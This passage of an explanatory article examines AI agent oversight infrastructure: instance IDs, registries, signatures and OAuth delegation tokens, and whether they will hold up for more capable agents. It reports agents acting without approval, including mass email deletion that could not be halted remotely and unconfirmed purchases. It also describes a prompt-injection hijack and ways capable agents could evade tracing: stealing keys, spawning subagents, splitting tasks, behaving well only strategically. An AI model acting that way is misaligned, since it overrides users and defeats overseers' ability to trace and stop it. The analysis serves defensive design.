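# Whether oversight infrastructure built for today's AI agents will work for more capable ones

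## The claim that today's agent oversight tools will serve later

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and services, with limited human direction. Most of the widely used agents date from 2024 and 2025. They browse websites, fill in forms, send email, write and run code, and buy things. Agents affect people who never chose to use them, and those people often cannot tell which agent they are dealing with or who runs it. Engineers and lawmakers have begun to supply that information through identifiers for agents, verifiable records of who authorised them, and logs of what they did. Their main reason is ordinary trouble such as fraud and unwanted purchases. Some researchers think the same tools will also help reduce the risk from much more capable agents, while others doubt it.

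### Agents, instances and operators

There is no agreed boundary between ordinary software and an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, used four criteria instead of a definition. A product had to do most of its work without continuous user input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions. These criteria are fairly easy to meet. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code meet them, and so would a future system that could run a company unaided.

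An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a process on a computer, which the operating system numbers so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest. Two people who use the same product run two instances. One instance may be booking a flight while a malicious instruction hidden in a web page has made the other act against its user. A website that can only recognise the product has to admit both or block both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents, and counts them among the foundational controls.

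The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and a court or regulator could hold them responsible for it. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, which may be a website, a company, a person or another agent. The developer of the underlying model may be neither. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it without using the developer's servers or following its rules, so the developer may not know that the agent exists.

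### What the tools are for now

Fraud is the oldest of these harms. Chan and colleagues cite a case US prosecutors made public in 2024, in which one person generated synthetic music, created many fake accounts to stream it, and took millions of dollars from Spotify. The scheme depended on accounts that looked like separate listeners, and agents make these accounts cheaper to run.

Impersonation can be criminal or ordinary. In 2024, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer, another case that Chan and colleagues draw on. Customers also now routinely give an assistant their password, and when the assistant logs in, the company mistakes it for the customer. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that banks and airlines in particular find it increasingly hard to tell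 the two apart.

Most unauthorised purchases are small and embarrassing. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a shopper who wanted an agent to suggest a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one with her refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. Landymore's *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (2026) describes a November case in which an investor received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. The agent had put them in the cart, but the investor, unlike the shopper, had checked out himself, so a record of authority would have shown his approval.

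Such a record also does not settle who pays. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says Google's payment protocol for agents shows what each party to a disputed transaction saw, but does not help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes the chief executive of the identity company Nametag as saying that banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as the user's own. He has an interest in the matter, because he proposes more identity checks as the remedy.

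Websites also receive automated traffic they do not want. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Perplexity, an AI search company, as a case in which altered agent identifiers were used to get round websites' restrictions. Some companies have stopped trying to sort good agents from bad. The airline United (2026) announced on November 11 that it would restrict unauthorised third-party assistants altogether, naming unintended purchases and account changes among its reasons. Such rules also shut out agents that customers have sent in good faith. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) explains that an agent that logs in with valid credentials but does not identify itself looks the same to the platform as a malicious bot.

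None of these harms needs a very clever agent. That is why the step from here to advanced AI requires an argument.

### The argument for building early

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, uses the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they affect the world. A registry where a website can look up a model's operator counts as infrastructure, while training the model to follow instructions does not. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where lead author Chan works, argues in its summary of the paper that even a well-aligned agent gives the parties it deals with no assurance that a human will be held accountable if a user tells it to do something illegal.

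The 2025 catalogue groups nine kinds of tool under three functions. Attribution tools tie actions and other information to particular agents, users or other actors. Interaction tools govern how agents deal with others. Response tools detect and remedy harmful actions.

| Function | Tool | What it does | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a legal person | Car registration |
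| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent | Website security certificates |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify an instance and point to information about it | Aircraft tail numbers |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agent traffic apart from other traffic | Guest Wi-Fi networks |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag risky actions and let someone step in | Account freezes at a bank |
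| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Carries messages between agents under common rules | Email |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents | Escrow payments |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harm and responds to them | Public reporting of driving offences |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions | Reversal of a fraudulent payment |

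The abstract ends by saying that progress on such tools "can prepare society for the adoption of more advanced agents". This is a modest claim, since it doesn't promise that an identifier will restrain a system that is trying to cause harm. The conclusion describes infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms and says it is not a complete solution.

Chan explained more of the reasoning before the paper came out, in AXRP's *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He did not know how fast capabilities would improve or whether they would level off, so he looked for measures that people with very different expectations could accept. The worry may be spam calls from agents today, and later it may be agents that carry out cyberattacks or act on their own in a biology laboratory. He wants safeguards in the agents' environment in case alignment fails, either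 because training does not generalise to new situations or because competing companies put too little effort into it. He compared these safeguards to roundabouts, which societies build because even trained drivers make mistakes.

Filan split road safety into three parts: markings that help drivers see what to do, obstacles such as speed bumps that slow them down, and number plates that let the police find them afterwards. Chan thought the equivalent of clear markings would work for agents that already follow the law or respond to incentives. He thought identification would work even with bad agents, because other agents could refuse to deal with them. In his short talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan argued more generally that an agent trying to scam someone has to reach the victim and get money moved, so it has no effect on the world if everyone refuses to deal with it. This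 argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent, but it depends heavily on everyone else refusing to deal with bad agents, and Chan called enforcement an open question.

The comparison with roads is weak on the question of whether today's tools will work for more capable agents. Drivers are no cleverer now than they were a century ago, so road engineers never had to consider whether their designs would work on drivers who could outthink them. A lesser difference is that a number plate is bolted to a heavy object that the police can stop, while an agent's identifier is data attached to other data.

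The tools in the catalogue would also be affected differently as agents improve. Commitment devices become useful only when agents can negotiate and carry out complicated agreements, so progress makes them more useful. Agent channels may become less attractive, because part of their appeal is that agents find websites made for humans awkward to use. That makes this incentive a poor basis for governing more capable agents. Chan and colleagues warned that agents might soon stop having this difficulty, and that encouraging the use of channels could therefore be urgent.

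### Three things "transfer" can mean

Infrastructure built for today's agents transfers if it is still useful once agents are much more capable. Transfer can take three forms, which need different evidence.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the same tool will keep doing the same job, as a smoke alarm does when a new tenant moves in. A weaker form is that the tool will no longer suffice but will serve as the base for a better one. Chan gives an example of this weaker form in the interview. For now, an agent ID might show only that an agent is at work, with nothing about the user. If evidence mounted that agents were getting around their limits and acquiring new tools, the ID could be extended to include the name of an accountable person and a list of the agent's capabilities, so that others could be wary of it.

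The weakest form of the claim is that the organisations and habits that grew up around a tool will remain after the tool itself is obsolete. These could include an office that handles incident reports, engineers who know how to agree on a standard, and companies that expect an agent to say whom it represents. Chan and colleagues point in this direction when they suggest a body for agents comparable to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards.

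The sentence about preparing society is compatible with all three readings, though the rest of what Chan has said fits extension best. So a critic who shows that an identifier from 2026 could not constrain a far more capable agent has refuted unchanged use, which is not quite what Chan and colleagues claim. But defenders cannot cite a well-run standards committee as evidence that the identifier works.

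### What a digital signature proves

The digital signature is the component most likely to remain useful without changes. It shows that a message came from the holder of a particular secret, and many schemes for identifying agents rely on it.

The signer's software first generates a linked pair of keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message *m*, the software combines it with the private key and produces a short string, the signature *s*. The recipient then runs a check on three things, the message, the signature and the public key:

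Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = valid or invalid

If anyone alters a single character of the message in transit, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one, or producing a valid signature without the private key, should take more computing power than anyone has. The whole scheme depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are this hard to solve.

Most software identifies itself to websites with a line of text that any other program can send. A browser, for example, sends its name and version. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that agents send a similar line stating what they are and whom they represent, with a signature that websites can check against a public registry of operators' keys. Email already has a similar scheme. When Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agent products, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

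A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact message. It proves less than people tend to assume:

- It does not say who holds the key. For that, a registry or certificate authority has to vouch for the link between key and name, and Chan and colleagues note that IDs which depend on such authorities inherit their security flaws.
- It cannot distinguish the owner of a key from a thief who has copied it.
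- It does not show that the message is new. Someone who intercepts a signed request can send it again, unless the request includes a time or a number that the recipient accepts only once.
- It does not make the message true, or the action wise. The agent that bought the swimsuit could have signed its order perfectly well.

The last point also applies to certificates, which are signed claims about an agent. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (later TrustARC), a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. Better cryptography would not have fixed that. Research from 2009 found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

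A more capable agent is no better at defeating a cryptographic signature check, as long as the underlying mathematics holds. But it may be better at stealing a key, or at persuading a person or another agent to sign on its behalf.

### What the claim needs

Agent infrastructure can reduce risk from advanced agents only if it covers most of the agents that matter, not just most agents. Registering a million shopping assistants offers no protection from one unregistered agent that can break into a power company. Coverage is poor even among well-known commercial products. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI status by default for 21 of the 30 agents, and only seven published stable identifiers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the ability to trace harmful behaviour to an operator as missing, and offers a method for recovering the session and account behind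 an agent where a vendor hosts the model.

The identifier must also be hard to forge and hard to abandon. Signatures help prevent an agent from using someone else's identity, but they don't stop an agent with a bad reputation from returning under a new name or no name at all. How hard that is depends on how hard it is to get a new identity and on whether services will deal with an agent that has none.

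Someone also has to read the records and be able to act on them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) observes that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". Even if the actor is identified, the law may be unclear. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises two ways of filling this gap, drawn from Andrew Koh and Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2025 catalogue. One is to tie every agent to a legally responsible human, and the other is to give the agent legal personality and assets from which to pay a judgment.

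People overseeing agents also have to be able to intervene quickly enough. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she saw this and told it to stop, but could not halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Knowing exactly which agent was responsible was of little use to her until she got there.

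Finally, people must be able to change the design. Chan prefers infrastructure that governments and companies can make stricter or looser as evidence comes in. He contrasts this with a kill switch that lets one authority shut down any agent by its ID. He thinks the switch would be hard to remove once the large developers had built it in, and that a government might misuse it.

The three forms of transfer depend on these conditions to different degrees. Unchanged use needs coverage, a robust identifier and an effective reader of records. Unlike extension, it could still work if nobody can alter the design. Institutional carry-over depends least on the identifier, because an agency that has learned to investigate agents keeps its staff and legal powers when the tool it started with stops working.

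### Three objections

Some critics say open-weight agents will remain outside the oversight system. Anyone can run such an agent on their own hardware, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor it there. An operator who intends harm also has no reason to attach an identifier.

Another objection is that capable agents will get around the tools. An agent skilled enough to be dangerous may also be able to steal credentials, pass as a human customer, or divide a harmful task among many instances so that no single record looks alarming.

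The remaining worry is lock-in, where an early design persists because it has become too hard to change. The first to leave a common protocol loses traffic and gains little until others follow, so rules written for shopping assistants could still apply when agents are very different.

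## Identifiers for individual agent instances

Incident reports, certificates and bans all have to identify the agent they apply to, so most of the other infrastructure depends on agent IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each running instance of an AI system should have its own ID. The general idea has since become fairly standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

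### Why the ID belongs to an instance

The 2024 proposal deals mainly with digital assistants. It defines an instance of an assistant as a context window (the text the model is currently working from) together with the user who started it, which in practice means roughly one chat session. It uses this unit because an ID is meant to inform others, such as a hotel deciding whether to trust an agent, about anything that could affect that agent's behaviour. Another customer's session with the same model can't affect the agent unless the two sessions interact.

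Older credentials are too coarse to identify individual agent instances. An API token, the string a program sends to a service to gain access, usually identifies a user or device only at that service, so it can't be used to identify the same agent elsewhere. User accounts separate different customers' agents but not agents belonging to the same customer. In practice, identification is even coarser. According to figures in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

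### What an ID carries and who vouches for it

An ID in this scheme has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version joins a number for the system to a number for the instance. The attributes hold anything else others might need to know about the instance, such as earlier incidents, safety test results, the instructions the agent is running under, or which other instances it has created.

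For a first trial, Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID include just three attributes: the model's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out a fuller record, with the operator, the person who authorised the work, the available tools, the scope of the authority and its expiry date. A short ID is enough to direct a complaint, but a service that decides in advance what an agent may do needs something closer to the fuller record, or a separate access token.

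The company that runs the AI system for its users issues the ID, and can do so automatically whenever someone opens a new session. The recipient then needs four things to be true:

1. The ID arrived as the issuer wrote it.
2. The named issuer really issued it.
3. It belongs to the instance that sent it.
4. The issuer deserves trust.

Ordinary web encryption meets the first condition, and a digital signature meets the second. The third is harder to meet because someone can attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. The paper suggests adapting C2PA, a standard that binds information about origin to photos and other content, to bind an ID to particular outputs of the agent. It leaves aside whether the issuer deserves trust and whether the attributes are accurate. As an example of inaccuracy, it cites OpenAI's release of new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published safety documentation.

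The main analogy for agent identifiers is the aircraft tail number, which leads to the incident and maintenance history of one aeroplane. The same record can include facts about every Boeing 747. This is a good model for the attributes attached to an agent's identifier, since some problems affect one agent and others affect the whole product. The analogy is poor for the identifier itself, because a tail number belongs to a single physical aircraft, while an agent can be copied quickly.

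### Why anyone would attach one

An operator gains little by labelling its own agent, so the pressure to do so has to come from others. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before large transfers. Websites could slow down traffic without one, and large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents. A proposed precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without a central enforcer after browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it.

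The 2024 paper, however, recommends only limited experiments with IDs. It also recommends that services keep admitting agents without them, so the penalty for not having an ID would be inconvenience. Two of its proposed incentives also relied on the limits of agents at the time. One was to require IDs at special interfaces, which have the same weakness as the agent channels in the 2025 catalogue. The other was to require an ID from anything that failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell humans from software, though the paper described CAPTCHAs as an interim option.

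### One booking, from start to shutdown

The following case adapts a scenario in the 2024 paper. A travel agency operates a booking agent, which runs on a hosting company's servers. "Honest presentation" here means only that the agent's requests include its own ID.

| Step | What happens | Does it depend on honest presentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The hosting company starts the instance and creates its ID, with a contact for complaints. | No. The company does this itself. |
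| Book | The agent asks a hotel site for twelve rooms and sends its ID along. | Yes. |
| Check | The site verifies the signature, finds no earlier incidents and confirms the rooms. | Partly. The check exposes a forged ID but may pass a genuine one that belongs to another instance. |
| Misbehave | Hidden text in a hotel review hijacks the agent, which starts reserving and cancelling hundreds of rooms. The site blocks the ID. | Yes. The block fails if the agent returns with another ID or with none. |
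| Report | The site sends the ID and its own logs to the hosting company. | Yes. With a borrowed ID, the complaint lands on an innocent customer. |
| Trace | The hosting company looks up the ID and finds the travel agency's account. | No. The records are the company's own. |
| Shut off | The hosting company stops the instance and warns the agency. | No for this instance. Yes for subagents on other companies' servers, which it can find only through the links they carry. |

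The hosting company can reliably trace an agent and shut it down because it controls both the database and the machine. The weak steps all involve the agent dealing with outsiders. One remedy is to have the hosting company's software, rather than the agent, add the ID to every outgoing request. This relies less on the agent's honesty and more on the host's. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that industry schemes for agent credentials all assume an honest host, and that none links the agent's declared configuration to what it then does.

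Without any ID, the hotel site could still cancel the agent's API token and block its network address, which would stop the agent there but leave it free to start again at the next site. The paper's claims about the advantage of IDs are fairly modest. In another scenario, which involves scam phone calls, the paper concludes that IDs might save investigators time but wouldn't make anything newly possible.

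### Copies, mergers and subagents

Unlike people and aeroplanes, agents routinely split in two, and the 2024 paper has rules for the common cases. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, the two instances get separate IDs, each linked to their shared ancestor. If software merges two instances, the merged instance gets a new ID linked to both originals, because they may keep running. A saved session that is reopened keeps its old ID because its history still affects what it does.

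These rules work as long as the hosting company can see what happened. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new session by hand, the new session has no recorded link to its ancestor. To catch this, the company would have to compare its customers' inputs for similarities, which the paper considers so invasive that it should be reserved for high-stakes settings.

Sometimes two copies of an agent have an equally good claim to the same ID. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent stored as a folder of files. Anyone who copies the folder to two servers has two agents with the same identifier, and neither is a forgery. One remedy in the paper is a lease, which gives only one copy at a time the right to act as the agent. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware.

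Agents' varied lifetimes are another difficulty. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want IDs that suit agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, and they want the system to track each agent's genealogy. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), however, warns that tying identities to short-lived instances could add needless complexity and create privacy problems. It favors identifying a lasting "logical agent" separately from whichever copy is running. That is reasonable for routing messages, but if an attacker hijacks one copy out of a thousand, the lasting name doesn't show which one to stop.

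Subagents combine these problems. In the scam-call scenario, one agent creates several others, possibly at different hosting companies, and each calls victims. The police can follow links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. A hosting company can insert these links for subagents on its own servers, but not for a subagent that the agent starts through a new account with a competitor.

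*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal analysis, explains why operators may not help much to make agents traceable. Anyone who uses agents risks liability, so even well-meaning people will prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace. The paper also estimates that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. In its fictional example, a household asks an assistant to improve its wifi. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies, and one of the agents breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one named in the logs.

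Arbel and colleagues call the link from an action to a responsible human "thin" identity, and they count the 2024 proposal as one way to provide it. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which picks out units with stable goals of their own, so that a penalty deters the agent that did the harm. If seventeen copies share a goal, shutting one down may not deter the others at all, however well each is labelled. They propose a company that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate that must accompany every legally valid act. The identity would then belong to an entity with property to lose, and the number of copies running inside it would matter much less. They don't expect enough voluntary adoption, and argue for legal mandates.

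### Pseudonyms and a registry

In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Hadfield brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry to design infrastructure for agents. The participants' ID scheme relies on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same customer, so two websites that compare their identifiers will find no match.

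An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the person or company legally responsible for it. The agent would show counterparties a pseudonym. Like a number plate, the pseudonym means little in itself, but a counterparty can ask the registry to trace it. The registry would also keep a profile of the agent, covering its models and their test results, the responsible party, its authority and who granted it, and possibly a description of its task. Counterparties would decide how much to check. A shop might ignore all this, while a bank might check that the pseudonym is registered and ask for proof of authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues say that none of this needs a new law or a new government body.

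The pseudonyms remove one advantage of the 2024 scheme, in which the hotel site and an airline would see the same ID and could discover that they had the same troublesome agent. With pairwise identifiers, they could discover this only through the registry, which would have to collect complaints as well as names. This would improve privacy towards websites but make the registry more powerful.

### A name tied to a domain, a key and a log

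The Agent Name Service is closer to actual use. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) described the original idea, a directory in which a registration authority checks applicants and a certificate authority certifies their keys. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it around domain names, the web addresses organisations already own.

When a company registers its customer support agent, the registration authority checks that the company controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a particular value in the domain's records. The company then gets an ordinary website certificate and a second certificate that ties a public key to a name made up of the domain and the software's version number, so versions 1.5.0 and 1.5.1 have different names. The authority also enters the registration in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. An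 agent that later connects to the support agent can check the certificates, have the support agent prove that it holds the private key, and look for the entry in the log.

The log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Its software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, represents the entire log. The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the log contains a given entry, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. If the operator later deletes an entry, the log will no longer be consistent with the roots already published.

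All of this identifies a version of some software at a domain. A thousand running copies of the support agent share one name, so the service cannot single out the one that an attacker has hijacked. The planned registration rate is also too low to give each copy its own name. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour, but a single processor running 20-millisecond agents one after another would run 180,000 in that time.

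Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with a payment agent that is about to send $50,000 to a supplier and may be dealing with an impostor using a similar domain. Basic registration doesn't solve this, because the impostor controls the similar domain and can register it too. The payer would have to insist on the optional company identifier. Courtney and colleagues also worry about a supplier that passes an audit and then changes its model without disclosing it. Their rules require a new version number for every change, but the supplier has to declare the change, and the paper leaves verification of the running code to future work.

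The draft expired in October 2026, although the project continues. The Agent Name Service home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts and leaves applications to decide what the agents they deal with may do.

### Privacy and control of the issuer

A person's agent may hold much more information about them than their browser does. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they wanted a cheap flight suited to a medical condition, for a job interview they were hiding from their employer. She fears that identifiers will allow different services to combine such details, even if none of them learns the person's name. She also questions whether identification is always necessary, since a service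 can verify that an agent has authority to do something without knowing who granted that authority. Engineers revising login standards have often blurred the distinction between the agent software and a running instance of it.

Chan and colleagues raised many of these concerns about their own proposal. Times and details in incident reports could reveal who a user is. Attackers could steal the database that connects IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. Companies might rank users by data attached to their agents' IDs and turn some away unfairly. They mainly propose keeping user identity out of most IDs and showing each party only what it needs. The workshop's pseudonyms and escrow protect users better from websites, but they do less against the registry, which can connect everything. They also don't help when the agent gives two shops the same delivery address.

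The Agent Name Service suits companies better than private individuals. A company wants people to know which agents are its own, but someone who registered an agent under a personal domain would leave a public entry that nobody could delete. Lookups can also reveal who is dealing with whom. The draft leaves the privacy of lookups to the separate services that help agents find each other.

Whoever issues IDs can also refuse to issue them. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, promised a system without centralised control when it announced that it would take on the Agent Name Service. The design allows any organisation to run a registration authority, but the draft still lists a marketplace of cooperating authorities as future work. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and runs an implementation of the service. The draft acknowledges that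 one company may run both the registration authority and the log meant to provide a check on it. Its main safeguard is to publish the log's root on an independent ledger, which would expose a rewritten history but would not help an applicant whom the authority had turned away.

People who run their own agents could be shut out too. For them, the 2024 paper points to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives website certificates to anyone who controls a site. A similar service for agents would let these people get IDs, but if IDs are free and automatic, a banned agent can get a new one, and one party can hold thousands.

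### Which parts need the agent to be weak

The signature checks and public log in these schemes should survive a large increase in agents' capability, because both rest on hard mathematical problems. A hosting company can still look up an instance and stop it, provided the agent has not broken into the company's systems or already copied itself elsewhere. The container design also lets an issuer add attributes later without changing the identifiers.

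Ancestor links and incident histories depend much more on the agent being weak. A capable agent can start a subagent without its host noticing. It can also behave well as long as a clean record is useful to it, in which case the record shows only that it hasn't yet had a reason to misbehave.

A lot depends on who can use the private key. Under the Agent Name Service, the hosting platform manages it, and the registration authority never sees it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, keeps the key inside an isolated part of the system and has a registry sign a card listing the maximum permissions the agent may ever be given. If the agent can request signatures but cannot read the key, it can't give the key to a subagent or take it to another machine. An agent good enough at hacking might still extract the key. But the defenders would be protecting one small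 component, which is easier than predicting everything the agent might try.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the agent's own private key the main anchor of its identity, and treats any action signed with that key as proof of who acted. If the agent can read the key, that proof depends on the agent keeping it secret. The agent could pass the key to another instance, and both would then sign as the same agent. Stopping the original would leave the other with working credentials until someone revoked them. The Agent Name Service draft aims to make revocations visible within five minutes, which is quick for a certificate authority, but an agent could take many actions in that time.

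Even when its key is isolated, an agent with a valid ID can make a purchase for an agent that has none. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. A more capable agent would presumably find such help easier to arrange. But the agent that helped has an operator on record, so investigators have somewhere to start.

Identifiers would help much less if the operator were the problem. The operator may own the server that holds the signing key, in which case it can sign whatever it likes. It could also run an open-weight model on its own hardware with no ID, and then the only remaining check is whether the services the agent needs will turn it away.

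## Delegated authority carried in access tokens

A shop that can identify an agent still doesn't know whether anyone has authorised it to buy anything. Authenticated delegation provides a verifiable record that a particular person or organisation gave a particular agent limited authority to act for them. The record is usually in an access token, a short digital credential that a service checks before it lets software act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this with login technology already used across the web.

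Proposals to carry an agent's delegated authority in access tokens build on two standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing their password, as when a calendar app reads bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login layer to OAuth, so that a company such as Google can confirm a user's identity to other services.

### The three tokens

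A user first logs in as usual to an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement of who has logged in. The user, or the agent's vendor in the background, then registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent receives its own credential, an agent-ID token. This token works like the IDs in the 2024 proposal and can list the agent's known limitations.

Next, the user signs a delegation token, which is the new part. It lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn the permission. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. If someone presents the delegation token with a different agent's credential, the hash doesn't match and the check fails.

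A service that receives all this can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed. It can't verify any of this from a borrowed password. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can, but the agent reads only text, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the standard caveat the agent adds. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

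The design reduces privacy because the identity provider takes part in the logins and can see which services a person's agents use. The provider could use pairwise pseudonyms, or the agent could present signed credentials without going through the provider.

### From plain language to a rule

Writing a good limit is harder than signing one. People tell agents what they want in ordinary sentences, and conventional software can't enforce a phrase such as "nothing sensitive". South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the sentence into a formal rule, which the user reviews before it takes effect. In their example, a user wants an agent to work in the projectAlpha directories but stay out of the financial folders. The model lists the project's directories, adds an explicit ban on "financials2023", and shows the user the result. A conventional access-control system then applies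 the rule without involving the language model.

They prefer rules about resources, such as files, databases and websites, to rules about tasks. It is unclear what "draft a financial report" includes, whereas a folder is either on the list of permitted resources or not. Task instructions can still guide the agent, but the list limits what it can access if it misunderstands them.

The translation is the weak point because the model may misread the sentence and the user may not notice, especially if the policy is long. An attacker who can insert text at this stage may obtain a broader policy than the user intended. Policies also go out of date as people add folders and accounts.

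### A 300-dollar trip

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday, a user named Ana types, "Sort out my trip to Lyon. You can spend up to $300 on travel in the next 24 hours." Her planning agent will book the flight itself. It starts a subagent to buy a train ticket and authorizes it to spend up to $80 of the $300.

| Credential | Who signs it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ID token | Identity provider | Ana's account and the time she logged in |
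| Planner's agent-ID token | Identity provider | The planner's identifier and known limitations |
| Delegation token | Ana | Hashes of the two tokens above; travel only; up to $300; expires at 9 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Subagent's token | Authorisation server | Ana's name, the subagent's and the planner's; rail tickets only; up to $80; expires at 9 a.m. on Tuesday |

The subagent gets its token through an exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defined this exchange before the current wave of agents. The request includes one token that represents Ana and another that represents the subagent. The authorisation server, which issues access tokens, checks both and returns one with narrower permissions.

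Two fields in the new token record who acts for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, distinguishes "sub", the person who gave the authority, from "act", whoever is using it. Here, "sub" is Ana and "act" is the rail subagent. A second "act" field, nested inside the first, names the planner, which passed Ana's authority to the subagent. Without an "act" field, the token would name only Ana, and the rail company couldn't distinguish the subagent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, as opposed to delegation.

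The planner's name is less reliable than the other two. The standard allows nested names but has no common rules for validating the path across several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The draft offers six ways to preserve that path.

The token also needs a way to record the $80. An ordinary OAuth permission is a short label, such as one granting read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) added a structured field that can hold an amount, a currency and a payee, so that a user can approve a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. But there is no standard way to compare two such grants, because the fields mean different things at different services. The authorisation server therefore needs its own rules to establish that $80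 is within $300 and that rail tickets count as travel.

When the subagent tries to buy a ticket, the rail site checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token is meant for this service. Then it compares the purchase with the limits. In this example, several sellers accept these tokens, and each sees only its own sales.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The subagent buys a $62 train ticket on Monday afternoon | Accepted |
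| It tries to buy a $95 ticket | Refused, over $80 |
| It tries to book a $70 hotel room | Refused, not a rail ticket |
| It buys another $62 ticket from a second rail site | Accepted |
| The planner buys a $290 flight | Accepted |
| The subagent tries to buy a $62 ticket at 10 a.m. on Tuesday | Refused, expired |

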